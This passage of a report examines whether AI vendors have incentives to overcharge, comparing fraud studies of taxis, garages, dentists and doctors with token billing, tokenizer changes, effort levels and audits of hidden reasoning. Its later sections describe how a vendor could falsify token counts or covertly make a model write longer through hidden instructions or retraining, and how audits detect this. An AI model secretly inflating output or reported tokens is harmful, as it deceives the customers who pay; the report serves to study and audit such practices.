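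Schneider also tested whether garages behave better when they expect repeat business. The undercover customers posed as either one-time customers or likely to return, and those who seemed likely to return did not get significantly better service. An experiment of this size could easily miss a modest benefit, but the result fits the earlier point that repeat business mainly discourages faults that customers notice.

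German garages did better on a narrower measure, whether they charged for repairs they had not done. *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?* (Rasch and Waibel, 2015) used the German Automobile Association's test visits to 134 garages and found that about 4.5% did so. Garages with more competitors nearby did this less often, while those in financial trouble did it more often. The study was observational, so the garages in financial trouble may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

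In an experiment reported in *Repairing the Damage* (Busse, Israeli and Zettelmeyer, 2017), garages also changed their first repair quote depending on how well informed the caller seemed. Trying to look informed can raise the price, though. *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* reports that customers who told a computer repair shop their own diagnosis paid more on average.

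For *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) sent one patient to 180 Swiss dental practices, so differences between patients' teeth could not explain differences in the advice. The patient was a man in his 20s with a recent X-ray and a superficial cavity in one tooth, according to The Journalist's Resource. Swiss guidelines recommend brushing such a cavity and checking it again after a year, not filling it. Fifty dentists, or 28%, nevertheless recommended treatment. If the practices were a random sample, the true rate would probably lie between 21% and 34%.

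This rate counts unnecessary recommendations, since the patient did not have his teeth drilled. Some of the 50 dentists may sincerely have preferred to treat early. But dentists with earlier appointments available, a sign of spare capacity, recommended unnecessary treatment significantly more often. This fits the advice to choose an expert with a long queue. However, the researchers could not assign busy schedules at random, and better dentists may be busier.

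*Health Services as Credence Goods* varied how wealthy and educated the patient appeared to dentists. In the published version, dentists recommended unnecessary treatment less often to the higher-status patient at standard visits. They may assume that such patients know more or are more likely to complain.

### When someone else pays

Even a buyer who could spot an inflated bill has little reason to look for one if someone else is paying. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning carelessness about costs or risks that fall on others. *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market* (Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2013) studies what sellers do when they expect this carelessness. An insured patient who asks for unnecessary tests is an example of ordinary moral hazard, while a doctor who orders them because she expects the patient not to mind is an example of the second-degree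 kind. Both increase the insurer's bill, so spending data alone can't distinguish them.

To isolate the seller's role, the researchers returned to Athens taxis. Every passenger told the driver they were not from Athens and asked for a receipt. Half also said their employer would reimburse them. The passengers otherwise behaved the same way, so any difference in fares between the two groups had to come from the drivers.

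LSE Business Review's *Taking uninformed consumers for a ride* (2017) reports that, in the final sample of 400 rides, mentioning the employer increased the share of passengers whom drivers overcharged from 20% to 37% and the average fare by 6.7%, but did not lead to longer detours.

In an earlier sample of 256 rides, 53 of the 74 cases of overcharging involved bogus surcharges, such as those for trips to or from the airport. Balafoutas and his co-authors offer two reasons why drivers added false charges instead of taking longer routes. Adding a surcharge takes no extra fuel or driving time, and a passenger who doesn't care about the fare may still care about arriving late.

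Drivers may also have felt less guilty about cheating a company than a person, though the employer pays more under either explanation. The researchers could not rule out this effect of guilt, but argued that it would not explain why only overcharging increased. That argument is weak, because a detour wastes the passenger's own time, so a driver willing to cheat only the company would also overcharge rather than take a detour.

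The two Athens experiments also show how much the base rate of overcharging can vary within one city. Drivers overcharged 6% of Greek passengers in the first experiment and 20% of passengers who did not mention an employer in the second. The second experiment used different routes and included women, whom drivers overcharged more often than men when no employer was paying. In the earlier sample, drivers overcharged 14% of men who did not mention an employer, compared with 8% of Greek visitors in the first experiment, but this difference could be due to chance.

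Insurance had a larger effect on computer repairs. In an experiment published in 2016, Kerschbamer and colleagues took computers to Austrian repair shops and told some of the shops that an insurer would cover the cost. The average bill was more than 80% higher at those shops. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, most of the fraud was billing for more working time than the repair took, but some shops also replaced parts unnecessarily. As in the taxis, sellers mainly inflated the quantity that the customer could not observe, since a customer can ask to see the old part but usually isn't there to time the repair.

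### When the margin rises with quantity

In medicine, what sellers provide depends partly on what they earn. Doctors can earn different fees for a caesarean and a natural birth, and several American studies have found that the caesarean rate responds to this difference, which is unrelated to the patient's medical needs. Kerschbamer and Sutter add that the likelihood of a caesarean depends on whether the woman has a doctor or a lawyer in her family. A doctor can question the diagnosis, and a lawyer makes it easier to hold the hospital liable. In Japan, where doctors may sell drugs themselves, they tend to prescribe those with higher mark-ups, even after researchers account for the patient's condition and the drug's effectiveness.

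A change in who profits from a test can have a similar effect. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a study of Medicare, the American public insurance program mainly for older people, from 1999 to 2005. Doctors who weren't radiologists had been referring patients elsewhere for MRI scans and earning no scanning fee. When they acquired their own scanners and could bill for the scans, the number of scans they ordered rose sharply. Some of the increase could be harmless, since a scanner in the building is convenient for patients and a doctor who expects to need many scans has more reason to buy one. But a doctor who has already paid for a scanner earns more from each extra scan than that scan costs to perform, much like an AI company with idle chips.

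Another study of Medicare found that doctors supplied more services when the program paid more for them, especially where doctors had a lot of discretion. This is good evidence that payment affects quantity, but weaker evidence of overtreatment, because doctors may have provided too little at the lower fee. The researchers in Athens could tell that the extra distance was waste because they knew the right route, but the Medicare study had no such benchmark for each patient's care.

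Capacity matters in medicine too. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a 1978 estimate that a 10% increase in surgeons relative to the population leads to about 3% more operations, other things equal. Some of this may reflect surgeons moving to places with more demand for surgery.

Financial advice had the worst rate of any of these markets. When researchers in India posed as customers and asked agents for advice on life insurance, as few as 5% of the recommendations in one setting suited the customer's needs. Agents commonly recommended products that paid them higher commissions instead, and customers could not judge the products themselves.

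### Which conditions hold for AI services

Across these markets, three conditions predict fraud: the buyer is uninformed, someone else pays, and the seller's margin rises with quantity. All three can hold for an AI service, though not for every customer.

Most people who ask a model about something they don't know reveal their ignorance by asking. A taxi passenger in Athens could hide his by naming only the destination, but a tenant who asks about a lease can't. Buyers often know even less about quantity. In Athens, this kind of ignorance went with false bills more than with detours, which is a reason to audit token counts as well as the length of answers.

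The second condition holds when an employer pays for the tokens. An employee who chooses high effort for every request gets any benefit, but the company pays the bill. Under an enterprise contract, the vendor knows from the start that a company is paying, whereas the taxi driver had to be told. The employee's impatience still gives some protection, because extra reasoning takes time and someone waiting for an answer may notice. That protection disappears when an agent works overnight and nobody is waiting. It also doesn't work against a false token count, which, like a false surcharge, causes no delay.

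Reports in 2026 described employers that encouraged staff to use tokens, and firms that then capped their use. Such heavy use is mainly ordinary moral hazard, or even the buyer's deliberate policy. Staff can run up a large bill without any misconduct by the vendor, so the bill is not evidence of padding. To find such evidence, an employer has to hold the employees' behavior constant, as the Athens researchers did, for example by sending the vendor a fixed set of tasks. A cap limits the company's loss but doesn't reveal its cause. If the vendor does pad its answers, staff also get less work done before they reach the cap.

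Whether the third condition holds depends on the contract. It holds under a per-token tariff when the vendor has spare capacity, as in the lease example. The closest medical parallel is a doctor who owns a scanner, decides whether a patient needs a scan, and earns a fee if she orders one. Under a flat subscription, the vendor's margin falls as quantity rises, so evidence on detours and unnecessary scans is of little use for predicting what subscribers should expect. The garages that missed the loose cable are a better comparison for subscribers, although those garages had little to gain from missing it.

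### Where AI vendors differ from taxi drivers

A taxi driver can size up each passenger before deciding whether to cheat. An AI company makes most of its decisions in advance, when it trains a model, sets the default effort level and writes the billing software, so no employee decides to lengthen a particular user's answer. A model can still give a longer answer when the wording of a question suggests that the user knows little about the subject. The extra length may be useful, since beginners often need more explanation than experts. Testers can detect the difference by asking the same question twice, worded once as an expert would ask it and once as a beginner would, but they would still need to find out whether the longer answer helps the beginner.

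The people who make these decisions also have weaker personal incentives than the driver. Athens drivers kept all the proceeds of fraud, whether they owned the taxi or leased it for a fixed fee. A salaried engineer doesn't receive a share of the revenue from each extra token, although bonuses, stock or revenue targets can bring the engineer's incentives closer to the company's. Systematic overcharging would probably require several people to know about it or overlook it, while a driver can invent a surcharge alone.

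The rates from taxis, garages and dentists can't be transferred to AI companies. The 28% figure comes from 180 dentists who each made their own decision, so it doesn't estimate the share of AI answers that are padded or the chance that an AI vendor is dishonest. A few companies supply much of the AI market, and each applies its policies to millions of requests. If one of them pads its answers by default, nearly all its customers are affected. An auditor therefore needs to measure each vendor separately, and again whenever the vendor changes its model or billing.

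Measuring an AI vendor is also much easier than measuring a taxi market. The 348 rides in Athens took about 128 hours of driving. A program could send 348 questions to a model in minutes, for about $70 even at the 20 cents charged for the long answer in the lease example. The Athens researchers could never repeat a ride with the same driver in the same traffic, but a program could repeat each question many times, which matters because a model may give a different answer each time. It could also change one thing at a time, such as the user's stated expertise or the type of account.

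The vendor's systems also record what the model generated and what the customer paid, whereas an invented taxi surcharge may leave no trace except the passenger's memory. A regulator with access to these records could compare the two. The GPS logger gave the Athens passengers a measurement of the route that did not depend on the driver, but an ordinary customer has no independent way to measure hidden reasoning tokens. Undercover testing matters here too, since a vendor that recognizes an auditor's account could treat it better than the rest.

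## Checking the token count on the bill

A customer can't check the token count for hidden reasoning. Even when all the text is visible, the count depends on how the model split the text into tokens, and only the vendor observes that.

### One text, several counts

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a user who asks for the oldest city in the world. The model answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". A dishonest vendor could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word. The user can't prove which split the model used.

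In the paper's model, a vendor's profit is what it charges for the tokens it reports minus what it spends on the tokens it generates. Reporting more tokens raises revenue without raising costs, so a price per token always rewards overreporting. Competition can strengthen this incentive. A vendor that advertised half its rival's price and reported twice as many tokens would earn as much per answer, and would attract buyers who compare only price lists. Buyers who compare the cost per completed task would see that the two vendors charge the same.

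False token counts would be harder to sustain if a vendor had to publish the probability that the model gave to each token it reported. Many vendors let a model choose only among the most likely next tokens, which rules out some ways of splitting the text into tokens, and a customer who saw the probabilities could contest those splits. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest split that would still look plausible is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves the problem quickly in every case.

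That result rules out only a quick, reliable way to find the largest plausible overcharge, so a vendor could still profit from a smaller one. The researchers tested this with 600 prompts and a small Llama model set to write unusually varied text. The extra tokens came to as much as 11.2% when the model could choose from a wide range of tokens, but only 0.28% when the range was narrow. Vendors also have a legitimate reason to keep the probabilities secret, because competitors could use them to learn how a model works.

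### Charging by the character

The alternative is to remove the reward for a false count. Artola Velasco and colleagues study all price lists that set a price for each token and add them up. They prove that the vendor has no reason to misreport how a text was split into tokens only if the text's price is the sum of the prices of its characters.

If two splits of the same text had different prices, the vendor would gain by reporting the more expensive one. Removing that incentive requires charging the same price for every split. One possible split is into single characters, because tokenizers normally include each character as a token. The price of any split must therefore equal the total price of the text's characters. If every character has the same price, the bill depends only on the length of the text.

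For example, the tenant's 1,200-word answer about the lease is about 1,600 tokens, or 6,400 characters. At $40 per million tokens, it costs 6.4 cents, but a vendor that reported 2,000 tokens would collect 8 cents. To charge per character instead, the vendor multiplies its token price by the average number of tokens per character, here one quarter, which gives $10 per million characters. The answer then costs 6.4 cents however the vendor reports splitting it into tokens, and the tenant can check the character count in a word processor.

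The vendor's costs would still depend on tokens, so some customers would be less profitable than others. Suppose generating a million tokens costs the vendor $20. The tenant's answer costs the vendor 3.2 cents, half the price it charges. If another language needs twice as many tokens for the same number of characters, an answer of the same length costs 6.4 cents and leaves no profit. In the researchers' test of the same Llama model, between 92% and 94% of answers remained profitable after the switch, depending on the original margin. Those that lost money included answers to prompts in languages other than English.

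The plain-language summary of *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, describes this as a benefit because speakers of other languages often pay more per character now. But the change would also give vendors a reason to serve those customers worse. Vendors could instead charge more per character for some scripts, which the theorem allows.

Charging by the character works only for text the customer can see. The tenant can't count the characters or tokens in hidden reasoning, which made up 89% of the billed output in the algebra example from the first section. Charging by the character also wouldn't stop a vendor from making the answer itself longer.

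### Auditing hidden reasoning

Two designs from a research group at the University of Maryland let an outside auditor check hidden reasoning without publishing it. The first, by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, works by commitment and spot checks:

1. The vendor divides the reasoning into blocks of, say, 256 tokens. It converts every token and every block into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, using a program the auditor has chosen.
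2. The vendor combines these lists into a single short code and sends it to the auditor. The code commits the vendor to its account of the reasoning, because changing any token later would produce a different code.
3. When a customer questions a bill, the auditor picks blocks at random, starting with 30% of them by default, and asks for about 10% of the tokens in each. It checks that the vendor's replies match the original code.
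4. The auditor then tests whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. This should expose filler.
5. If the results are unsatisfactory, the auditor samples more blocks. If they remain so after the last block, it flags the bill, and the customer can ask the vendor to show the reasoning.

The paper's best detection rate, 94.7%, was for bills where invented tokens outnumbered genuine ones three to one. When the vendor forged 10% of the tokens, the audit caught it about 40% of the time. Sun and colleagues reply that a vendor has less to gain from small distortions. That is true of a single bill, but a vendor that adds 10% to every bill raises its revenue by 10% at almost no cost.

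Honest vendors would also face false alarms. The relevance test rejected about 12% of genuine blocks, partly because real reasoning contains passages that contribute nothing to the final answer. A flag on one bill is therefore weak evidence. An auditor would learn more by comparing how often it flags a vendor's bills with how often it flags bills whose counts it knows are right. A customer can't start such an audit alone, because the vendor has to cooperate throughout.

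The second design, by Wang and colleagues, estimates how much reasoning a request should have needed. The vendor releases a sample of prompts with the model's reasoning and answers. The auditor uses this sample to train a small language model to estimate the number of reasoning tokens from the prompt and answer alone. When a customer asks the auditor to check a request, a sorting program identifies its subject, such as coding or medicine, and selects the version of the small model trained on that subject. The auditor compares the estimate with the billed count and flags the request if the gap exceeds a set tolerance.

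One version of the predictor came within 33% of the true count for 88% of general questions, 64% of mathematics problems, 60% of medical questions and 58% of coding tasks. With a 33% tolerance, the audit would wrongly flag about four in ten accurate bills for medical questions, and it would also miss moderate overcharging. If the predictor estimated 2,624 reasoning tokens for the algebra problem, a bill for 3,400 would still pass.

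Errors partly cancel over many requests. The same predictor's total was off by about 5% for general questions and 17% for medical ones. The method therefore suits a company reviewing a month of bills better than a tenant with a single bill. It also needs a new sample whenever the vendor releases a model whose reasoning is longer or shorter.

In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three token audits, including both of these, and found that the audits fail when the vendor supplies the evidence. They propose remedies that would make the count depend on something the vendor doesn't control. One is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor designed to prevent its operator from tampering with it. It would count the tokens and sign a receipt for each request, which would establish the count for visible text.

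For hidden reasoning, the receipt would also have to prove that the model generated those tokens while answering that request. This would require certified hardware to run the model, a cryptographic proof of the computation, or a third party with access to the model to run the request again. With certified hardware, customers would have to trust the chip maker instead of the AI vendor. Hoque and colleagues discuss these remedies but have not built them, and the cost of running them at scale is an open question.

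Some less demanding measures would make cheating harder, though they wouldn't prove any count correct. The auditor can choose its relevance test after the vendor has committed to its reasoning, or train the predictor on data that someone else has verified.

### The Claude Opus 4.7 tokenizer

A bill can also rise when the price per token stays the same and every count is accurate, because the vendor can change how text is split into tokens. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it kept the price of Opus 4.6, $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, but introduced a new tokenizer. Anthropic disclosed that the same input could produce roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the content. At the top of that range, input that cost $5 with Opus 4.6 costs $6.75 with Opus 4.7.

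The company's stated reason was that the new tokenizer "improves how the model processes text". It also disclosed that Opus 4.7 reasons more at higher effort levels. In its own coding evaluation, it found that the model used tokens more efficiently overall, but the company advised customers to measure the difference on their own traffic.

OpenRouter was well placed to check vendors' token counts because it keeps its own count of every request, with every four ordinary characters counted as one token. This count does not change when a vendor changes its tokenizer. Summerville, in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, used it to analyze more than a million requests from customers who had switched from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 as their main model. In this analysis, cost means the average charge for the same amount of text, as measured by OpenRouter's count.

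| Prompt length in tokens | Rise in tokens for a given amount of text | Extra tokens billed at the discount for repeated text | Change in median answer length | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 45% | Few | −62% | −1.6% |
| 2,000 to 10,000 | 42% | 56% | +4% | +27.2% |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | 34% | 9% | +30% | +25.2% |
| 25,000 to 50,000 | 32% | 64% | +13% | +21.3% |
| 50,000 to 128,000 | 32% | 77% | +19% | +11.9% |
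| Over 128,000 | 33% | 93% | +26% | +15.3% |

Costs rose by 12% to 27% except for the shortest prompts, where much shorter answers offset the higher count. They rose less than the token counts partly because Anthropic gives a 90% discount on text it has recently processed and stored, which long prompts often repeat. Customers may have used the two models for somewhat different work, so the figures don't perfectly isolate the tokenizer's effect.

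The increase also varies widely with the text. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, ran the same documents through Anthropic's counter for both models. The token count for a set of instructions for the model rose 46%, from 5,039 to 7,335, which is above Anthropic's range. The count for a 30-page PDF rose only 8%.

OpenRouter's result is compatible with Anthropic's. OpenRouter measured the cost of a given amount of text, while Anthropic measured the tokens needed to reach a given score on coding tasks. If the new model finishes a job in fewer attempts, the job can cost less even though each page of text costs more.

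The change raised the price of processing a given text, but it was not overcharging, since Anthropic announced the new unit and nothing in these measurements suggests a false count. The additional tokens also raise Anthropic's costs, but if it earns a fixed margin on each token, its profit on the same text rises in proportion. That gives it an incentive to adopt a tokenizer that splits text more finely, though this is not evidence that revenue motivated the change, for which Anthropic gave a technical reason. If Anthropic had charged per character, customers would have paid no more for the same text, and Anthropic would have borne the extra cost.

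Later releases show why buyers should consider the token price and the tokenizer together. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, also has a new tokenizer, which Anthropic says produces about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6's. Sonnet 5 costs $2 for input and $10 for output, a third less than Sonnet 4.6's $3 and $15, but the same text costs only about 13% less. Anthropic had planned to raise the price to $3 and $15 in September, which Willison described as effectively an increase over Sonnet 4.6. In August, Anthropic made the lower price permanent instead.

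Claude Fable 5.2 uses the same tokenizer as its predecessors. Anthropic's *Token counting* lists six Fable and Mythos models, from version 5 to 5.2, that use the tokenizer introduced with Opus 4.7. So when Fable's output price fell from $50 to $40 in November 2026, the same text became 20% cheaper.

When Willison looked into it, OpenAI had not confirmed whether GPT-6 used the same tokenizer as its GPT-5 models. He cites a test by another developer, William Liu, in which seven models from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 gave identical token counts on all 31 sample inputs. This is good evidence that input tokens were still counted the same way.

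### Known cases and available checks

The four studies of false counts and audits discussed above report no case of a major AI vendor falsifying its token counts. Their experiments used openly available models, or text from such models, to test what a dishonest vendor could do or an auditor could detect. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that vendors are honest, because outsiders have no reliable way to detect a false count of hidden reasoning.

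A large vendor that billed for a few extra tokens would risk its reputation and breach its own terms of service. Artola Velasco and colleagues argue that this may not deter it, since carmakers falsified emissions data despite close regulation. The example shows that large companies sometimes take such risks, not that AI companies do. The paper also points to the growing number of small vendors, which have less reputation to lose, so a buyer with limited time should check small vendors first.

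Input is the easiest part of the bill to check. Anthropic offers a free counter, and OpenAI publishes a tokenizer that customers can run on their own computers. Playcode, which runs an online coding service, sent the same text to several Claude models and compared the billed input with the counter's prediction. Anthropic billed 2,541 tokens for Opus 4.6 and 3,191 for Opus 4.8, both exactly as predicted, and the test cost about 8 cents. Anthropic produces both the counter and the bill, so the match shows that they are consistent but is weaker evidence than an independent count would be. A small difference does not necessarily mean the bill is wrong, because Anthropic has described the counter's result as an estimate.

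To check the output count, the buyer can subtract the reported reasoning tokens from the total and compare the result with a count of the visible text. In the algebra example, the buyer can check only 326 of 2,950 tokens this way. Some models let the buyer switch reasoning off for a test, so that all the output is visible. Claude Opus 5 allows this except at its highest effort levels, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Fable 5.2 always has reasoning enabled. A correct count in such a test doesn't verify the number of hidden reasoning tokens on other requests. Nor does a summary of the reasoning, which is the most that Anthropic provides for Fable 5.

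A buyer can also copy OpenRouter's method by recording the character count and billed tokens for visible text. If 6,400 characters of similar English text was once billed as 1,600 tokens and is now billed as about 2,100, the tokenizer has probably changed, even if the price list hasn't.

A buyer can monitor hidden reasoning by sending the same test prompts at the same effort level every month and after each model update, repeating each prompt several times because token counts vary. The default effort level is medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and high on Fable 5.2, so a customer who switches from Opus to Fable without setting it may get more reasoning. A sudden rise in the count at a fixed effort level justifies asking the vendor for an explanation, but the model may simply be reasoning more, as Anthropic said of Opus 4.7.

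The buyer can limit the possible loss without verifying anything by setting a maximum number of output tokens per request. On Claude models, reasoning counts toward this limit. At $40 per million output tokens, a limit of 5,000 should keep the output charge for one request to at most 20 cents. If the limit is too low, the model can use it up on reasoning and return no answer.

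## Checking whether the work fits the task

An accurate bill can still include thousands of tokens that the task did not need. To check, a buyer has to run the model on the same tasks at a lower effort level. If the model solves just as many, the extra reasoning was overtreatment. If it solves fewer, the lower level may be undertreatment, depending on what a solved task is worth to the buyer.

### The cost of a solved task

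The test needs a fixed set of tasks for which the buyer already knows the right result, just as the researchers in Athens knew the shortest route. These could be support requests that staff have already resolved or software bugs with automated tests. The buyer runs the whole set at each effort level, then again with an instruction to keep answers short, and records the accuracy, billed tokens and cost of each run. The buyer then divides each run's total cost by the number of tasks solved to get the cost per solved task.

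Suppose one vendor charges $25 per million output tokens and uses 4,000 tokens on a typical task, while another charges $10 and uses 12,000. Both solve 90% of the tasks. Ignoring the cost of input tokens, an attempt costs 10 cents with the first vendor and 12 cents with the second. Including failed attempts, each solved task costs 11.1 cents with the first and 13.3 cents with the second. The second vendor therefore costs 20% more per solved task, even though its price per token is 60% lower.

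When accuracy also differs, the buyer needs to know the price of each additional correct solution as well. In *OckBench*, Du, Kang and colleagues (2025) ran 200 problems in mathematics, programming and science through OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at two effort levels. The costs below cover output only.

| Effort level | Problems solved | Average output tokens | Total cost | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
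| Medium | 172 | 4,692 | $28.20 | 16 cents |
| Extra high | 180 | 13,271 | $79.60 | 44 cents |

The higher level solved eight more problems for an extra $51.40, or $6.43 each, so it is worth paying for only if a correct answer is worth more than that to the user.

Eight problems out of 200 could also be luck. If the two levels were equally accurate and ran on separate sets of problems, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. The usual standard for a test is a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of finding one that is. For two accuracies p₁ and p₂, this requires roughly

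tasks per setting = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

Detecting a rise from 90% to 92% takes about 3,200 tasks per setting, or $320 per setting at 10 cents per task. Detecting a rise from 90% to 95% takes only about 430. Running the same tasks at both settings reduces the number needed, because only tasks whose results differ between the settings affect the comparison. If 4% of the tasks succeed only at the higher setting and 2% succeed only at the lower one, about 1,200 tasks are enough.

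Differences in length are much easier to detect than differences in accuracy, since they are often twofold or more. A buyer with 200 tasks can easily show that one setting uses three times as many tokens as another, but not that the extra tokens are useless. If a test that small finds no clear difference in accuracy, that is only weak evidence of waste.

Instructions to be brief need the same care. In April 2026, Anthropic told the model in Claude Code, its coding tool, to write at most 25 words between actions and 100 words in its final response unless the task required more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, broader testing later found that the instruction lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3% on one test. The company removed the instruction after four days.

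### How much length varies between models

In 2025, Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. The open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens, and up to 10 times as many on simple factual questions. The study covered 19 models, according to VentureBeat.

The factual questions are the clearest evidence of overtreatment. Every model could name the capital of Australia without reasoning, yet the reasoning models used hundreds of tokens on average for questions like this. The test set was tiny, though, with five factual questions, six mathematics problems and a few logic puzzles. Open weights don't seem to be the cause. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, averaged 3,104 and 268 reasoning tokens respectively on the same problem about apple trees.

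Du and colleagues found a larger gap among newer models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at its maximum effort level, solved 82.5% of the problems with an average of 83,585 tokens. GPT-5.4, at medium effort, solved 82% with an average of 3,177, so DeepSeek used 26 times as many tokens for nearly the same accuracy. DeepSeek still cost about half as much for the whole set, $4.70 against $9.50, because its price per token was much lower. Buyers should expect a smaller gap in token use on ordinary work, since the researchers chose problems on which models differ most in output length.

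The results for Claude conflict with Anthropic's description of its models. Opus 4.7 averaged 7,481 tokens on these problems and Opus 4.6 averaged 28,582, with nearly the same accuracy. Yet Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as more verbose, and most OpenRouter customers who switched to it got longer answers. Opus 4.7's new tokenizer can't explain the conflict, because it produces more tokens for the same text. Different tasks and settings might explain it, so buyers have reason to test the models on their own work.

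A long answer can also mean that a model lacks the ability to do the task well. In the Qwen3.5 family, the largest model solved 67.5% of the OckBench problems and the smallest solved 21.5%, but the smallest wrote 4.4 times as much. Its extra output seems to reflect low ability more than an incentive to oversell.

Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, separate such causes with a simple formula:

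correct answers per 1,000 tokens = 1,000 × share of tasks finished × share of finished tasks answered correctly ÷ average tokens per task.

One study gave 25 models puzzles that describe several people, change their circumstances step by step, and ask about one of them at the end. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about equally accurate, at 76% and 75%, but Gemini used 14,416 tokens per puzzle and o4-mini used 6,232. Gemini was usually right when it finished, but it often hit the token limit before finishing. Many other inefficient models finished but got more answers wrong. They were not especially wordy, so telling them to be brief would not help.

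Each puzzle also has a measure of the work it requires, based on the number of conditions to check and relevant changes to track. The models used between 13.7 and 127 tokens per unit of work, a ninefold range.

Among current vendors, the choice of effort level can matter more than the choice of model. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, ran Claude Fable 5.1 at five effort levels on its Intelligence Index, a collection of tests. Output rose from 13.1 million tokens at the lowest level to 143.7 million at the highest, while the score rose from 58 to 66. The last step, from extra high to maximum, added one point and raised the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76.

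Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the two models got the same score at maximum effort on a different version of the index. GPT-6 Astra used 27,000 output tokens and cost $3.26 per task, while Fable 5.1 used 78,000 and cost $7.63. The firm puts the cost per task at $6.44 for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, and $7.76 for the slightly weaker Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis divides the total cost by all the tasks in its tests, solved or not, so these figures understate the cost per solved task, especially for weaker models.

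### Training as a rival explanation

Models can learn to write too much even if nobody profits from it. Developers commonly show people two answers to the same question and record which one they prefer. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will like, and then train the language model to score well with it. If people tend to pick the longer answer, the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores, and the language model learns to write them.

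In the key experiment, published in 2023 as *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a rule based only on length. Training with this rule reproduced most of the improvement from the usual method. Much of the apparent gain in helpfulness therefore came from longer answers, at least for the judges used at the time.

Automated judges also favored longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues reported that one GPT-4 model beat its own ordinary answers 64% of the time when told to be verbose, and 23% of the time when told to be concise. They added a statistical correction that estimates which answer would win if both were the same length, which narrowed the range to 42–52%.

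People's preference for length explains long visible answers better than it explains long hidden reasoning, which they don't see. Much of the training for reasoning rewards correct solutions to problems with checkable answers. Unless that training also penalizes length, a model loses no reward by checking its work once more. Nous Research suggests that developers of open-weight models may have optimized for benchmark scores instead of the cost of everyday use.

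Developers have since worked on both problems. Nous Research found that successive closed models used fewer tokens, while newer DeepSeek and Qwen models used more. Du and colleagues shortened the reasoning of some models with training that takes a problem's difficulty into account. Anthropic says it used training, instructions and product changes to make Opus 4.7 less verbose. Excess length is therefore harder to excuse as an unnoticed side effect of training in a 2026 model than in a 2023 one, though this doesn't show that it is deliberate.

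### Telling billing from training

If billing causes excess length, output length should change with pricing. The easiest way to check is to compare vendors with different pricing, and so far this gives the billing explanation little support. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 used 48 million tokens on the Intelligence Index, GPT-5.1 used 81 million and Gemini 3 Pro used 92 million. Claude had the highest price per token and the lowest token use. By September 2026, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, yet Fable produced almost three times as much output.

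The billing explanation also doesn't fit the open-weight models well. They were the wordiest models in the Nous Research study, yet other companies often host them, so the developer earns nothing from many of the tokens. But vendors differ in training, customers and costs as well as prices.

A better comparison uses the same model under two pricing plans, which keeps the training the same. A buyer could send one set of tasks through both a flat subscription and an account billed per token. The first run should use each product's default settings, where a vendor could easily act on its incentive. A second run with the same effort level and instructions on both would show whether any difference remains. With an open-weight model, the buyer can also run a copy on rented hardware and compare it with the version a vendor sells. If the vendor's answers are consistently longer at the same settings,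 the model's original training can't be the reason.

The remaining option is to compare the periods before and after a price change. When OpenAI moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the price per token rose to 2.5 times its previous level, and token use on coding tasks fell to a third. Under a simple theory of padding, token use would have risen, but the comparison proves little because the model changed along with the price.

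A contract change that leaves the model the same would be more informative, such as OpenAI's move from per-message charges to token rates in some enterprise agreements. The buyer would run the same tasks before and after the move, both on the account that switches and on one that keeps the old contract. If tokens per task rise by 12% on the first account and 10% on the second, the new pricing can explain only about 2 percentage points of the rise.

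### An audit for covert lengthening

A vendor could also serve the advertised model, count every token correctly and secretly make the model write more. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, first showed that this is feasible. They tried five methods, ranging from hidden instructions to retraining, on four open-weight models. Each method made the average answer at least ten times as long, while accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points on average.

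Their audit relies on the fact that a model already pushed to write at length has little room to write more. It works from outside, without the vendor's cooperation:

1. The auditor sends the vendor 20 questions.
2. In separate requests, the auditor sends the same questions with an added request for a longer answer.
3. Each question scores 2 points if the second answer is no longer than the first, 1 point if it is longer by up to 60%, and 0 otherwise.
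4. The auditor adds up the three highest scores. A total of 3 or more, out of a possible 6, raises an alarm.

A dishonest vendor might lengthen only some of its answers. Averaged over every share of lengthened answers, from none to all, the audit raised an alarm 85% of the time, rising to 94% with 50 questions. The false-alarm rate was 0.02% for 20 questions when the models had no background instructions, but it reached 7.3% in the worst case, for one model told to be a helpful assistant.

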